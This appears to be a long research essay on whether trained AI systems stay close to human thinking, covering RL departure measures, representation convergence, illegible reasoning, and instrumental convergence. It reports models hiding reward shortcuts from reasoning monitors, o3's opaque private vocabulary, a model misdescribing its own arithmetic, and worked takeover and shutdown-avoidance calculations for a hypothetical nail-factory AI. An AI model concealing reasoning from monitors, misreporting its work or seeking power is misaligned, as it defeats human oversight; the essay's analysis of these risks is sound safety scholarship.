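Reinforcement learning could in principle move a language model far from human text. Researchers often measure how far it does with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the *base models* they started from on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a large base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

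Yue and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. This would keep the departure fairly small. An answer the base model gives once in 1,024 attempts has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, so training the model to give it every time would raise its log-probability by only 10 bits.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. They trained models on new tasks by reinforcement learning and by imitation of fixed examples. Reinforcement learning reached similar performance with a smaller KL divergence from the original model, even without a penalty on divergence, and the models forgot less. It learns from the model's own answers, so it tends to find a good solution near the starting point. In a small test with images of digits, the researchers also trained a model to imitate examples chosen to require the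 least possible divergence, and this caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So staying close to the original model protected the old abilities, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

The changes also seem to be concentrated in a few places. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared the probabilities that base and trained models gave to each next word fragment. The probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. Where they differed, training mostly reordered fragments that were already plausible. Inserting a small share of the trained model's choices into the base model's answers recovered the accuracy gained from training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites another experiment in which an opening cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from training.

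But changes to a small share of the words can add up to a large departure. Suppose an answer has 10,000 fragments and training changes 2% of them, each by a tenth of a bit on average. The whole answer departs from the base model by 20 bits. A bound on harm would have to use that total, because the harm depends on the whole answer.

Most of the 2026 work that repeats the comparison supports Yue and colleagues, at least for typical training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, but the base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. Most of the gains came from the trained models finishing within the length limit or being right more often. Problems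 that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these apparent breakthroughs held up.

Other results show that this limit is not fixed. In a controlled experiment, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found hard problems that the base model almost never solved in 1,024 attempts but the trained model solved reliably within 16. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), training also makes some problems solvable that the base model failed 256 times. These gains are not visible in the total number of solvable problems because a larger number of other problems become unsolvable as training continues.

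In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why new solutions are hard to reach. A common training method scores several answers to the same problem and rewards each by how far its score exceeds the group's average. If every answer fails, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues first gave the model worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then used reinforcement learning, and repeated this twice. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

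This explanation makes a sudden leap of 40 bits very unlikely, because the model would never find the solution by chance. It doesn't rule out a gradual departure of that size, since each round of training can bring slightly harder problems within reach, and the departures add up. Yang's models had at most 32 billion adjustable numbers, and all had trained on competition mathematics, so the results are weak evidence about what would happen if a leading company's model were trained for much longer on a wide range of tasks.

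They also measure what models can do, but a model's character can change without any new ability. The models that learned to write insecure code and then praised dictators had not become better at solving problems. A small departure from the pretrained model is therefore some reason to expect the resulting model to keep human concepts and habits, but it doesn't prove that the model will keep good ones.

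### Unusual compared with what?

The figures so far, like any count of bits, depend on the baseline, and "what people would do" can describe very different baselines. A thousand people working for a century may routinely achieve a result that one person would almost never achieve in a day.

That group has about 36.5 million working days if everyone works every day. Suppose each day is an independent attempt, and the group has a one in ten chance of reaching some result. One person's chance on a single day is then about one in 350 million. An AI that always reaches the result departs by about 28 bits from one person working for a day, but by only about 3 bits from the group.

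The larger baseline makes the AI look more ordinary but doesn't make it safer. If one person causes a disaster on one day in a billion, the group has about a 3.6% chance of causing at least one in a century. Multiplying by ten gives a bound of about 36%, close to the 35% from the calculation for one person. The group helps only when its members build on one another's work. They can then do things that nobody could do in a day, so there is at least some human record of how such projects turn out.

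A strong optimiser must therefore produce outcomes that are unusual by some human baseline, since strong optimisation means reaching improbable results, but it doesn't need an unusual goal. An AI might find a factory layout that people would hit on once in a trillion attempts while wanting only the high output that the owner wants. An AI with an alien goal, on the other hand, might behave exactly like a diligent employee for as long as people could switch it off, which would be a departure of 0 bits from human behaviour.

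Large departures from human behaviour do take away the reassurance of experience. People know roughly how dangerous ordinary factory plans are because they have tried so many of them. At 40 bits, they can no longer use that experience to put a limit on the risk, and safety depends much more on whether the AI's ranking of plans includes everything that matters.

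## Do more capable systems think in alien ways?

A system can be alien in how it represents the world, how it reasons, or what solutions it produces, and it can be alien in one of these ways without the others. A pocket calculator stores numbers in binary and adds them differently from how people usually do, but its answers are familiar. Alien cognition, as defined earlier, must both differ from human thinking and be hard for people to follow or learn. Much of the evidence concerns only whether a system's thinking differs from ours.

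### Do better models represent the world alike?

When a neural network processes a photograph, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a *representation* of the photograph. Photographs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that different networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one learns only from images and another only from text. The proposed reason is that images and text come from the same world, so a good enough model of either should recover the same underlying structure.

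Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect more capable models to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions rather than the many elaborate ones that would fit the same data.

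Comparing the lists directly would be meaningless, because the seventh number in one network has nothing to do with the seventh number in another. The researchers therefore compared neighbours. For each item *i*, they found the *k* items nearest to it in network A and the *k* nearest in network B, and counted how many appeared in both sets:

overlap = average over all items *i* of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

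Suppose six captioned photographs show a dog, a wolf, a cat, a dog lead, a bus and a lorry, and *k* is 2. A vision model might place the wolf and the cat nearest to the dog, while a language model that reads the captions places the cat and the lead nearest. The models share one of the dog's two neighbours, so the dog scores 0.5. This is only slightly above chance, because two unrelated models would share *k*/(*n* − 1) = 2/5 of their neighbours on average, where *n* is the number of photographs.

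Huh and colleagues compared models' ten nearest neighbours for each of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, so the score expected by chance was about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the scores reached only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. That is far above chance but still far from a shared picture of reality. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

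### What exactly do the models share?

Several papers in 2026 tested the hypothesis again. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the way similarity is measured can by itself make larger networks look more alike. When each item is represented by a long list of numbers and only a few items are compared, many measures give even unrelated representations a positive score. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

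To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and computed the same best-match score each time. They took as a threshold the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (maximum − threshold)

Any score below the threshold counts as 0. If the threshold is 0.30 and the maximum is 1, an observed score of 0.44 becomes 0.14/0.70 = 0.20.

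Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity, compares the overall arrangement of all the items. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that more capable models become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how they arrange the items overall. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

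You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores distances, based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. Agreement about which links belong to the tree also grew with the models' size. It then fell sharply when the researchers required the lengths of the links to match as well, which they did by giving each shared link the weight

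w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are the rescaled distances in the two models and a smaller τ is stricter. If one model puts two items 10% further apart than the other does, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. Across the 204 pairs, the average score at τ = 0.01 was less than 6% of its original level, both for neighbours and for trees.

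The supposedly global measure, which compares spanning trees, mostly repeats the local one. Each tree links every item to its nearest neighbour, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared.

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration refutes global convergence. In one family of language models, calibrating the best match across layers turned a positive trend in CKA (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85), but the trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers. That family had only three sizes, so neither trend is strong evidence. In another family, rescaling the numbers differently beforehand reversed the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap, from 0.70 and 0.84 to −1.00 and −0.92. Trends that depend on such a choice are weak evidence for either side of an argument about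 superintelligence.

The agreement is also coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour test with more items to choose from. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may reasonably match it to another car in the same pose, while a language model may just as reasonably choose a caption about the same make of car.

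Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the fact that adding items makes the test finer. For example, two people might agree about which ten countries are most like France but disagree about which ten villages are most like a particular French village. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of items, agreement stayed stable. So the fall shows that the original test could not detect agreement about details, but it doesn't show that the models disagree about broad categories.

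Language models may not keep getting closer to vision models as they become more capable. Koepke and colleagues ranked 55 language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, and found that the original trend toward vision models no longer held among the recent ones. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by tests closer to next-word prediction. Longer captions increased the similarity only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the captions isn't the whole explanation.

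### Agreement with people

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that they represent the world as people do. Two binary calculators represent numbers in the same way as each other, but differently from a child who counts on her fingers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often set out to build human-like systems, so convergence may partly reflect what people choose to build. They also expect that single-purpose systems, such as those that predict protein structures, may find efficient shortcuts that other systems don't share.

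Neuroscientists compare networks with people more directly. They show the same images to a network and to a person or monkey, fit a simple formula that predicts the brain's responses from the network's internal activity, and check its predictions on images they held back. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, did this with over 600 vision models and eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in macaques and from several kinds of human brain scan. More training improved the predictions, but the improvement levelled off for every kind of recording. Adding training images helped more than making the network larger. With enough training, very different designs predicted the brain's responses about equally well.

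This counts against the simplest version of the claim, which implies that vision models should become less brain-like as they improve. But the match with the brain also depends on the images used in training. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) compares networks of the same kind, each trained on 10 million images of either cells, satellite views or everyday scenes centred on people. The networks trained on everyday scenes matched human brain activity best. A system trained mainly on data that people never see might therefore end up less like us.

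The results for language are similar but more disputed. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that brain alignment rises with performance in both vision and language models, with diminishing returns. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used functional MRI, which measures brain activity through blood flow. Most of the studies that looked at size found that larger language models predicted brain activity better. However, larger models also represent text with longer lists of numbers, which make almost anything easier to predict. When one team controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another team found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, came close to the best alignment.

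A deeper problem is that a model can predict a brain's activity without working like a brain. A weather forecast predicts fairly well how many people will carry umbrellas, but it doesn't work like a person deciding whether to take one. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this difference in *Only Brains Align with Brains*. They compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who watched over 1,000 three-second videos. On the usual measure of prediction, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

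The researchers then looked at relations between brain regions. Activity in an early visual region of one person's brain predicts activity in some of another person's regions well and in others badly, and this pattern is similar across people. A model that resembles the early region should reproduce the pattern. Every model matched it less closely than human brains match each other, and some of the models that ranked highest on the usual test did poorly. One reason is that a powerful network can predict simple and complex regions equally well, which no single brain region does. Höfling and colleagues also cite *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) for evidence that the link between performance and brain alignment has recently broken down.

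*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, using data from six people watching three hours of a television comedy. The networks that captured more of the recordings' standard features agreed more with one another. They also agreed more with language models on a global measure, but not on a local one. Gröger and colleagues found nearly the reverse for vision and language. With only six viewers and one programme, the study is more a reason for caution about both patterns than a finding of its own.

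All these experiments concern seeing pictures and understanding ordinary sentences. They suggest that capable networks sort familiar things into roughly the same categories as people but organise the details differently. They are much weaker evidence of how a network represents an unsolved problem in mathematics, for which no human brain provides a standard of comparison.

### Strange reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so the reward does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early example, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

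OpenAI's model o3 developed its own vocabulary. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) quotes o3's private reasoning, in which words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" appear constantly, often with no clear meaning. Jose examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) and found that most produced some unreadable reasoning, especially on hard questions, before giving clear final answers.

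The odd text may be a useful private code, or it may be a harmless leftover, like the "um" in human speech, that training never removed. Jose found evidence for both. When the models had to answer using only the readable parts of their reasoning, their accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts seem to matter. But when a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were no more likely to be right. Text can also be useful to its writer and unreadable to everyone else without being alien, as a colleague's rough notes sometimes are.

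Some models avoid unreadable reasoning, which is better evidence that capability doesn't require it. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception in Jose's study. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read and lowered performance only slightly. These results cover models from 2025, and keeping reasoning readable could lower performance more with harder tasks or longer training.

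Readable reasoning may also leave out what matters. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts mentioned in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers in late 2026 therefore face a trade-off, because the reasoning may drift away from ordinary language if they leave it alone and may become a less reliable record if they put pressure on it.

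The computation inside the network can differ from the written account even when nobody has put such pressure on the account. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model's explanation was the method taught in school, carrying the one. The method it used is unfamiliar, but the researchers could explain it in a sentence, so it meets only half of the definition of alien cognition. People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking, though we have more experience of when to distrust those accounts.

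### Errors no expert would make

A system's mistakes can reveal differences from human thinking that don't show when it performs well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs at the board game Go. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late, although a human amateur would notice it. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

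KataGo played superbly in the positions it usually met, but it evidently had no general grasp of when a group of stones is safe. This is good evidence that superhuman performance can rest on something quite unlike human understanding. It is weaker evidence that superhuman performance requires this, because nobody has shown that a program with a more human grasp of Go would play worse.

The errors of recent language models often look more familiar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Some of these faults are also common in doctoral students. But these were ordinary research tasks, not a search for strange failures like the one Wang and colleagues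 ran on KataGo. A fair comparison would require searching just as hard for strange errors in the newest models.

### Can people follow the solutions?

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of alien solutions, because a computer can verify a proof before anyone understands it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean, independent checks confirmed the 17-million-line proof within a day.

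Five days later, a 76,000-line version appeared, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). At ten seconds a line, one reader would need about 24 working years for the first version and about five weeks for the second. More than 99% of the original length was therefore unnecessary, so length can't have measured how deep or strange the ideas were. Lean also requires the small steps a mathematician would skip, so translating even a conventional proof into Lean makes it much longer.

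On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space has some smaller part of the space that it never moves a point out of. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) reports that an internal model found a transformation with no such part, and that proof checkers confirmed the argument.

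The difference in length partly reflects the kind of problem. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, while the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many numbers. Length is also a poor guide to how easily an expert can grasp the central idea. An expert can get lost in five pages that depend on an unfamiliar construction, yet follow thousands of pages of tedious but plain argument. The 1976 human proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, needed a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians complained that the proof was long and unilluminating, but its strategy was clear.

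Shortening a proof helps show whether people struggle with it only because it is long or because its ideas are strange. A shorter, better organised version should solve the first problem, but if the ideas are strange, readers will still need new concepts before they can follow it. The Riemann proof passed the first stage quickly, but it is only two weeks old, which is too recent to know how many mathematicians will come to understand it well enough to use its ideas elsewhere. It also doesn't show the machine's way of thinking in isolation, because Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

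A chess experiment tested more directly whether people can learn a machine's ideas. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts inside it that human players might lack. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which they found by comparing the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with those it rejected.

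They then kept only the candidate concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They also tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept those that improved its choices in new positions. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then attempted a fresh set. All four did better on the fresh set than on the first. The grandmasters found some of the ideas unnatural because the moves went against principles that strong players normally follow.

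This is encouraging, but the study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions. The second filter also removed concepts that a weaker network could not learn, which are probably the ones people would find hardest. The study therefore supports the claim that people can learn some superhuman ideas, even when a system develops them without human examples, but it doesn't measure what share of AlphaZero's ideas people can learn.

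### Does capability require alien cognition?

The claim that more capable systems must think in alien ways would be true if every way of becoming highly capable led to thinking that people couldn't follow, but this evidence doesn't establish that. As vision models improved, they became better at predicting brain activity, at least up to a point. Some strong reasoning models write in clear English, and chess grandmasters have learned ideas from a program that taught itself to play. These cases don't prove that the most capable future systems will be understandable, but they remove the simplest argument that they can't be.

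There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that training for results alone does not keep a system's thinking close to ours. KataGo could play Go at a superhuman level without understanding a basic danger, and reasoning models drifted into private vocabularies when training rewarded only their answers. Systems that learned human concepts in pretraining start out thinking more like people, but longer reinforcement learning could make their thinking less human. How alien it becomes will depend partly on what developers train for and what they are willing to give up to keep it readable.

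For anyone supervising such a system, the second half of the definition matters more than the first. An unfamiliar way of adding two numbers is harmless once someone has worked it out. But a system that produces new ideas faster than people can learn them would be dangerous, even if each idea is learnable. People would have to rely on checks that don't require understanding the ideas. Lean can check a mathematical proof this way, but there is no equivalent for a plan to reorganise a factory or an economy.

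## What instrumental convergence claims, and what it needs

People may be able to predict some of what an AI will try to get even if nobody can follow how it thinks. A chess player who can't understand a strong program's strategy can still expect it to protect its queen, because a queen helps with almost any plan for winning. Instrumental convergence extends this idea beyond chess, where some subgoals may help with almost any final goal.

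Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Such systems would improve themselves, make their goals explicit, and protect both those goals and the measurements they use to judge success. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom avoids the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist, and lists five subgoals. An AI that wants to make as many nails as possible would have a reason to pursue each of them:

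- Survival: if it is still running next year, it can make more nails.
- Goal preservation: if its goal changed, it would probably make fewer nails. (As the timing problem showed, this assumes that it judges the future by its present goal.)
- Self-improvement: better reasoning would help it find better ways to make nails.
- Better technology: more efficient machines would make more nails from the same steel and energy.
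- Resources: more steel, energy and computing power would also mean more nails.

Each of these reasons can fail, as Bostrom points out. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect one copy if another with the same goal will survive. Extra intelligence may not be worth the resources it takes if an agent can rely on expert advice or has little left to work out. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A world government might avoid a technology that would make rebellion easier. And an agent that arrives after its rivals have claimed everything may have nothing left to acquire.

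### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad divides the thesis into three claims of increasing strength:

1. Certain subgoals would help with a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those subgoals.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom's definition contains the first two claims, and he treats the second as following from the first. It doesn't follow, because the first claim is about each goal separately, while a person considers all their goals when deciding what to do. Thorstad, for example, would refuse to rob a bank even with no risk of being caught.

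The third claim needs a further argument because it concerns how much power agents would seek. Thorstad pursues money in the sense of hoping to receive a salary every month. Many people do, but far fewer would seriously harm others to get money, and most don't want to rule the world.

### When would an agent seize power?

An agent that judges its options only by their expected results will try to seize power if

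p × V(success) + (1 − p) × V(failure) > V(best alternative)

where p is its chance of success and V is the value of each result by the agent's own goal. Suppose the nail factory's AI expects to make 100 million nails if it keeps working for the owner. If it seized every steel plant in the country, it could make 10 billion. If it tried and failed, people would switch it off and it would make none. On these invented figures, it should try if p is above 100 million divided by 10 billion, or 1%. That low threshold depends on five conditions:

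1. The goal is never satisfied. If the AI wants 100 million nails and no more, a takeover offers it nothing. If it always wants more but values only the square root of the number of nails, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%.
2. The time horizon is long. If only this year's nails count, and seizing the plants would take two years, success is worth no more than failure.
3. Few rules limit the means. An AI that refuses to take other people's property will reject the takeover before calculating anything, though it may look for methods that the rule doesn't cover.
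4. Success is a real possibility. With a 0.5% chance, an AI with exactly the same goal goes on working for the owner.
5. Trade or cooperation would not do nearly as well. If the plants' owners will sell the AI enough steel for 5 billion nails, the threshold rises to 50%.

An agent with a never-ending goal and a long time horizon has reason to keep gathering resources. Whether it would disempower people to get them depends more on the rules it follows, its chances of success and its alternatives.

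Caring less about later years is a weaker protection than having a deadline. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future at a steady rate and must decide whether to send out one more spacecraft 100 million years from now. Viewed from today, the benefit is almost zero, but so is the value of the resources the launch would use, because the same discount applies to both. The expansion could therefore go on indefinitely. A steep discount might still prevent it from starting if the agent had to use the resources long before it got the benefits.

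A low chance of success may not protect people for long either. Bostrom describes an AI that cooperates with people because this is the best way to calculate more digits of pi. Its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity.

The benefits of cooperation could also disappear for a sufficiently capable AI. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin recalls Immanuel Kant's argument that people have a reason to want a world in which they help one another, because their abilities are limited and everyone sometimes needs help. This is also a convergence argument, with a happier conclusion, but an AI that could do everything better and more efficiently by itself would not have this reason to cooperate.

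### One cup of coffee or as many as possible

Even an agent with a limited goal, such as making one cup of coffee, might find a use for great resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking, and gathers more resources for further checks, as long as no other option has higher expected utility.

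Suppose the coffee-maker is 99.9% sure that it has made a proper cup, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence by 0.09 percentage points and the second by 0.009. No number of checks can add more than 0.1 points in total. If checking has no downside, the coffee-maker will never stop. But if each check is as bad for it as losing 0.05 points of confidence, it will check once and stop.

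An agent that wants as many cups as possible never reaches this stage, because the millionth cup is worth as much as the first. It also has more reason to fight. The one-cup agent already has 99.9% of the most it could get. If it would lose the cup in a failed takeover, then trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 99.9%, even if success would remove all doubt. The agent that wants endless cups could find a takeover worth trying even with a tiny chance of success.

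A modest goal therefore protects people well against an AI that would have to take risks to gain power, but less well against one that could gather resources safely and with almost no effort. Even the one-cup agent has a strong reason to stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready.

### What does it mean to promote a goal?

Sharadin argues that the case for instrumental convergence has a gap, and reconstructs it as follows:

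1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources promotes them.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

The second premise sounds obvious, but its truth depends on what "promotes" means. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this raises the question of what to compare it with. One proposal uses the probability of success just before the agent acts. Sharadin tests this on an academic who wants tenure:

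| Publishing habit | Chance of adopting it | Chance of tenure with it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Sporadic | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before the academic chooses, the chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.91. Choosing to publish sporadically lowers the chance to 0.75, so on this definition that choice works against the goal. That seems wrong, because publishing sporadically is far better than publishing nothing. Other proposals compare the action with doing nothing, or with whatever the agent would have done instead, and they have similar problems.

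Sharadin's solution is to always state what an action is being compared with. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The second premise then has to include what the agent would do instead of acquiring extreme resources. If the alternative is acquiring nothing, the premise is plausible but not alarming. A man is more likely to achieve almost any goal by eating people than by eating poison, but nobody needs to fear him unless those are his only choices. If the alternative is acquiring a moderate amount, the premise would be alarming but is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class is better off without the million.

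On the other main account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. An agent that wants to count all the sand on a beach promotes its goal with each grain it counts, but not by becoming rich. This account fits instrumental reasons poorly. Buying a train ticket doesn't make the world much more like one in which the traveller has arrived, yet it is an obvious step towards getting there. Sharadin notes that supporters of the account usually combine it with one based on probability, which brings back the question of alternatives.

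Calculating digits of pi is a harder case for Sharadin, because more computers would always help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most superintelligent agents would have endless goals like this. Even for agents that did, having extreme resources is different from pursuing them. Sharadin would be happy to have many millions of dollars but doesn't want to spend a life chasing them. Pursuing extreme resources is also harder than pursuing moderate ones, and can fail in worse ways.

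The demand for a definition of "promote" is less damaging than it looks, because the argument doesn't need one. An expected utility maximiser compares all its options and takes the best, without first checking which of them promote its goal. The argument therefore depends on how many goals make acquiring extreme resources part of the best option, and the examples of gum and middle-class life show that the proportion is lower than "nearly all".

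The distinction between having and pursuing is more important, but it may shrink as technology improves. Bostrom expects that once a superintelligence can build a self-copying spacecraft, launching one would be enough to begin colonising much of the observable universe. Pursuing vast resources would then take little more effort than deciding to have them.

### Could plans be dangerous without a planner that wants anything?

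These arguments are about agents with goals, so an AI without goals might seem safe. In an online exchange with Yudkowsky in September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that an AI trained to answer questions or prove theorems could understand the world better than people do and still be much less of an agent. Human ambition depends on emotions and rewards that evolution built in, and an AI trained on mathematics might not need them.

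Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from a system searching for an output that will lead, given how the world works, to a result with a high score. Every output affects the world in some way, even if a comment in the program's code describes the task as purely intellectual.

On this view, the danger lies in effective plans, whatever produces them. A program with no desires could search for the plan that would yield the most nails and only print it. It would test billions of plans in a model of the world and score each by the number of nails produced. A plan that also secures more steel and stops people from interfering will often score higher than one that is otherwise the same. The highest-scoring plan could therefore include both steps, and it would be dangerous whether a person or a machine carried it out.

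Ngo asked whether a mind could aim at something like obedience instead of a result. Yudkowsky answered that the world is complicated, so even a simple result can require complicated behaviour. A rulebook that worked as well as a search would need instructions for a vast number of situations. This is a good argument against replacing the search with rules, but developers can also use rules to reject some of the plans a search finds, as Carlsmith proposes.

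Yudkowsky also doubted that people could build an AI that plans well only in safe subjects. An AI that could drive red cars would be very close to one that could drive blue cars, and he thought the reasoning needed for science was similarly close to the reasoning needed to take over the world. Ngo expected a much larger gap. Their views were closest on mathematics, where Yudkowsky thought a system might prove one very hard theorem by combining deep search with a huge memory for shallow patterns.

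An AI that proved very hard theorems without seeking power would give Ngo's side some support. But proving theorems doesn't require steel, money or anyone's cooperation, so that AI's behaviour would be weaker evidence about systems that plan factories or military campaigns.

The argument from plans does not assume that an AI wants anything, but it still depends on the five conditions, which now apply to how the program scores plans. If the score counts only this year's nails, or drops sharply when a plan breaks the law, plans to seize power will rank lower. The danger also depends on someone carrying out the plan. A person could read it first and refuse, if they understood what it would do.

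### Would subgoals make an agent considerate?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that pursuing something as a means makes an agent more careful than pursuing it as an end. Suppose a baker's only final goal is one chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, the baker doesn't care. But buying cocoa powder is only a subgoal, and breaking the eggs in the rush to buy it would make the cake harder to bake. The subgoal therefore comes with an unstated rule not to spoil the other things the cake needs.

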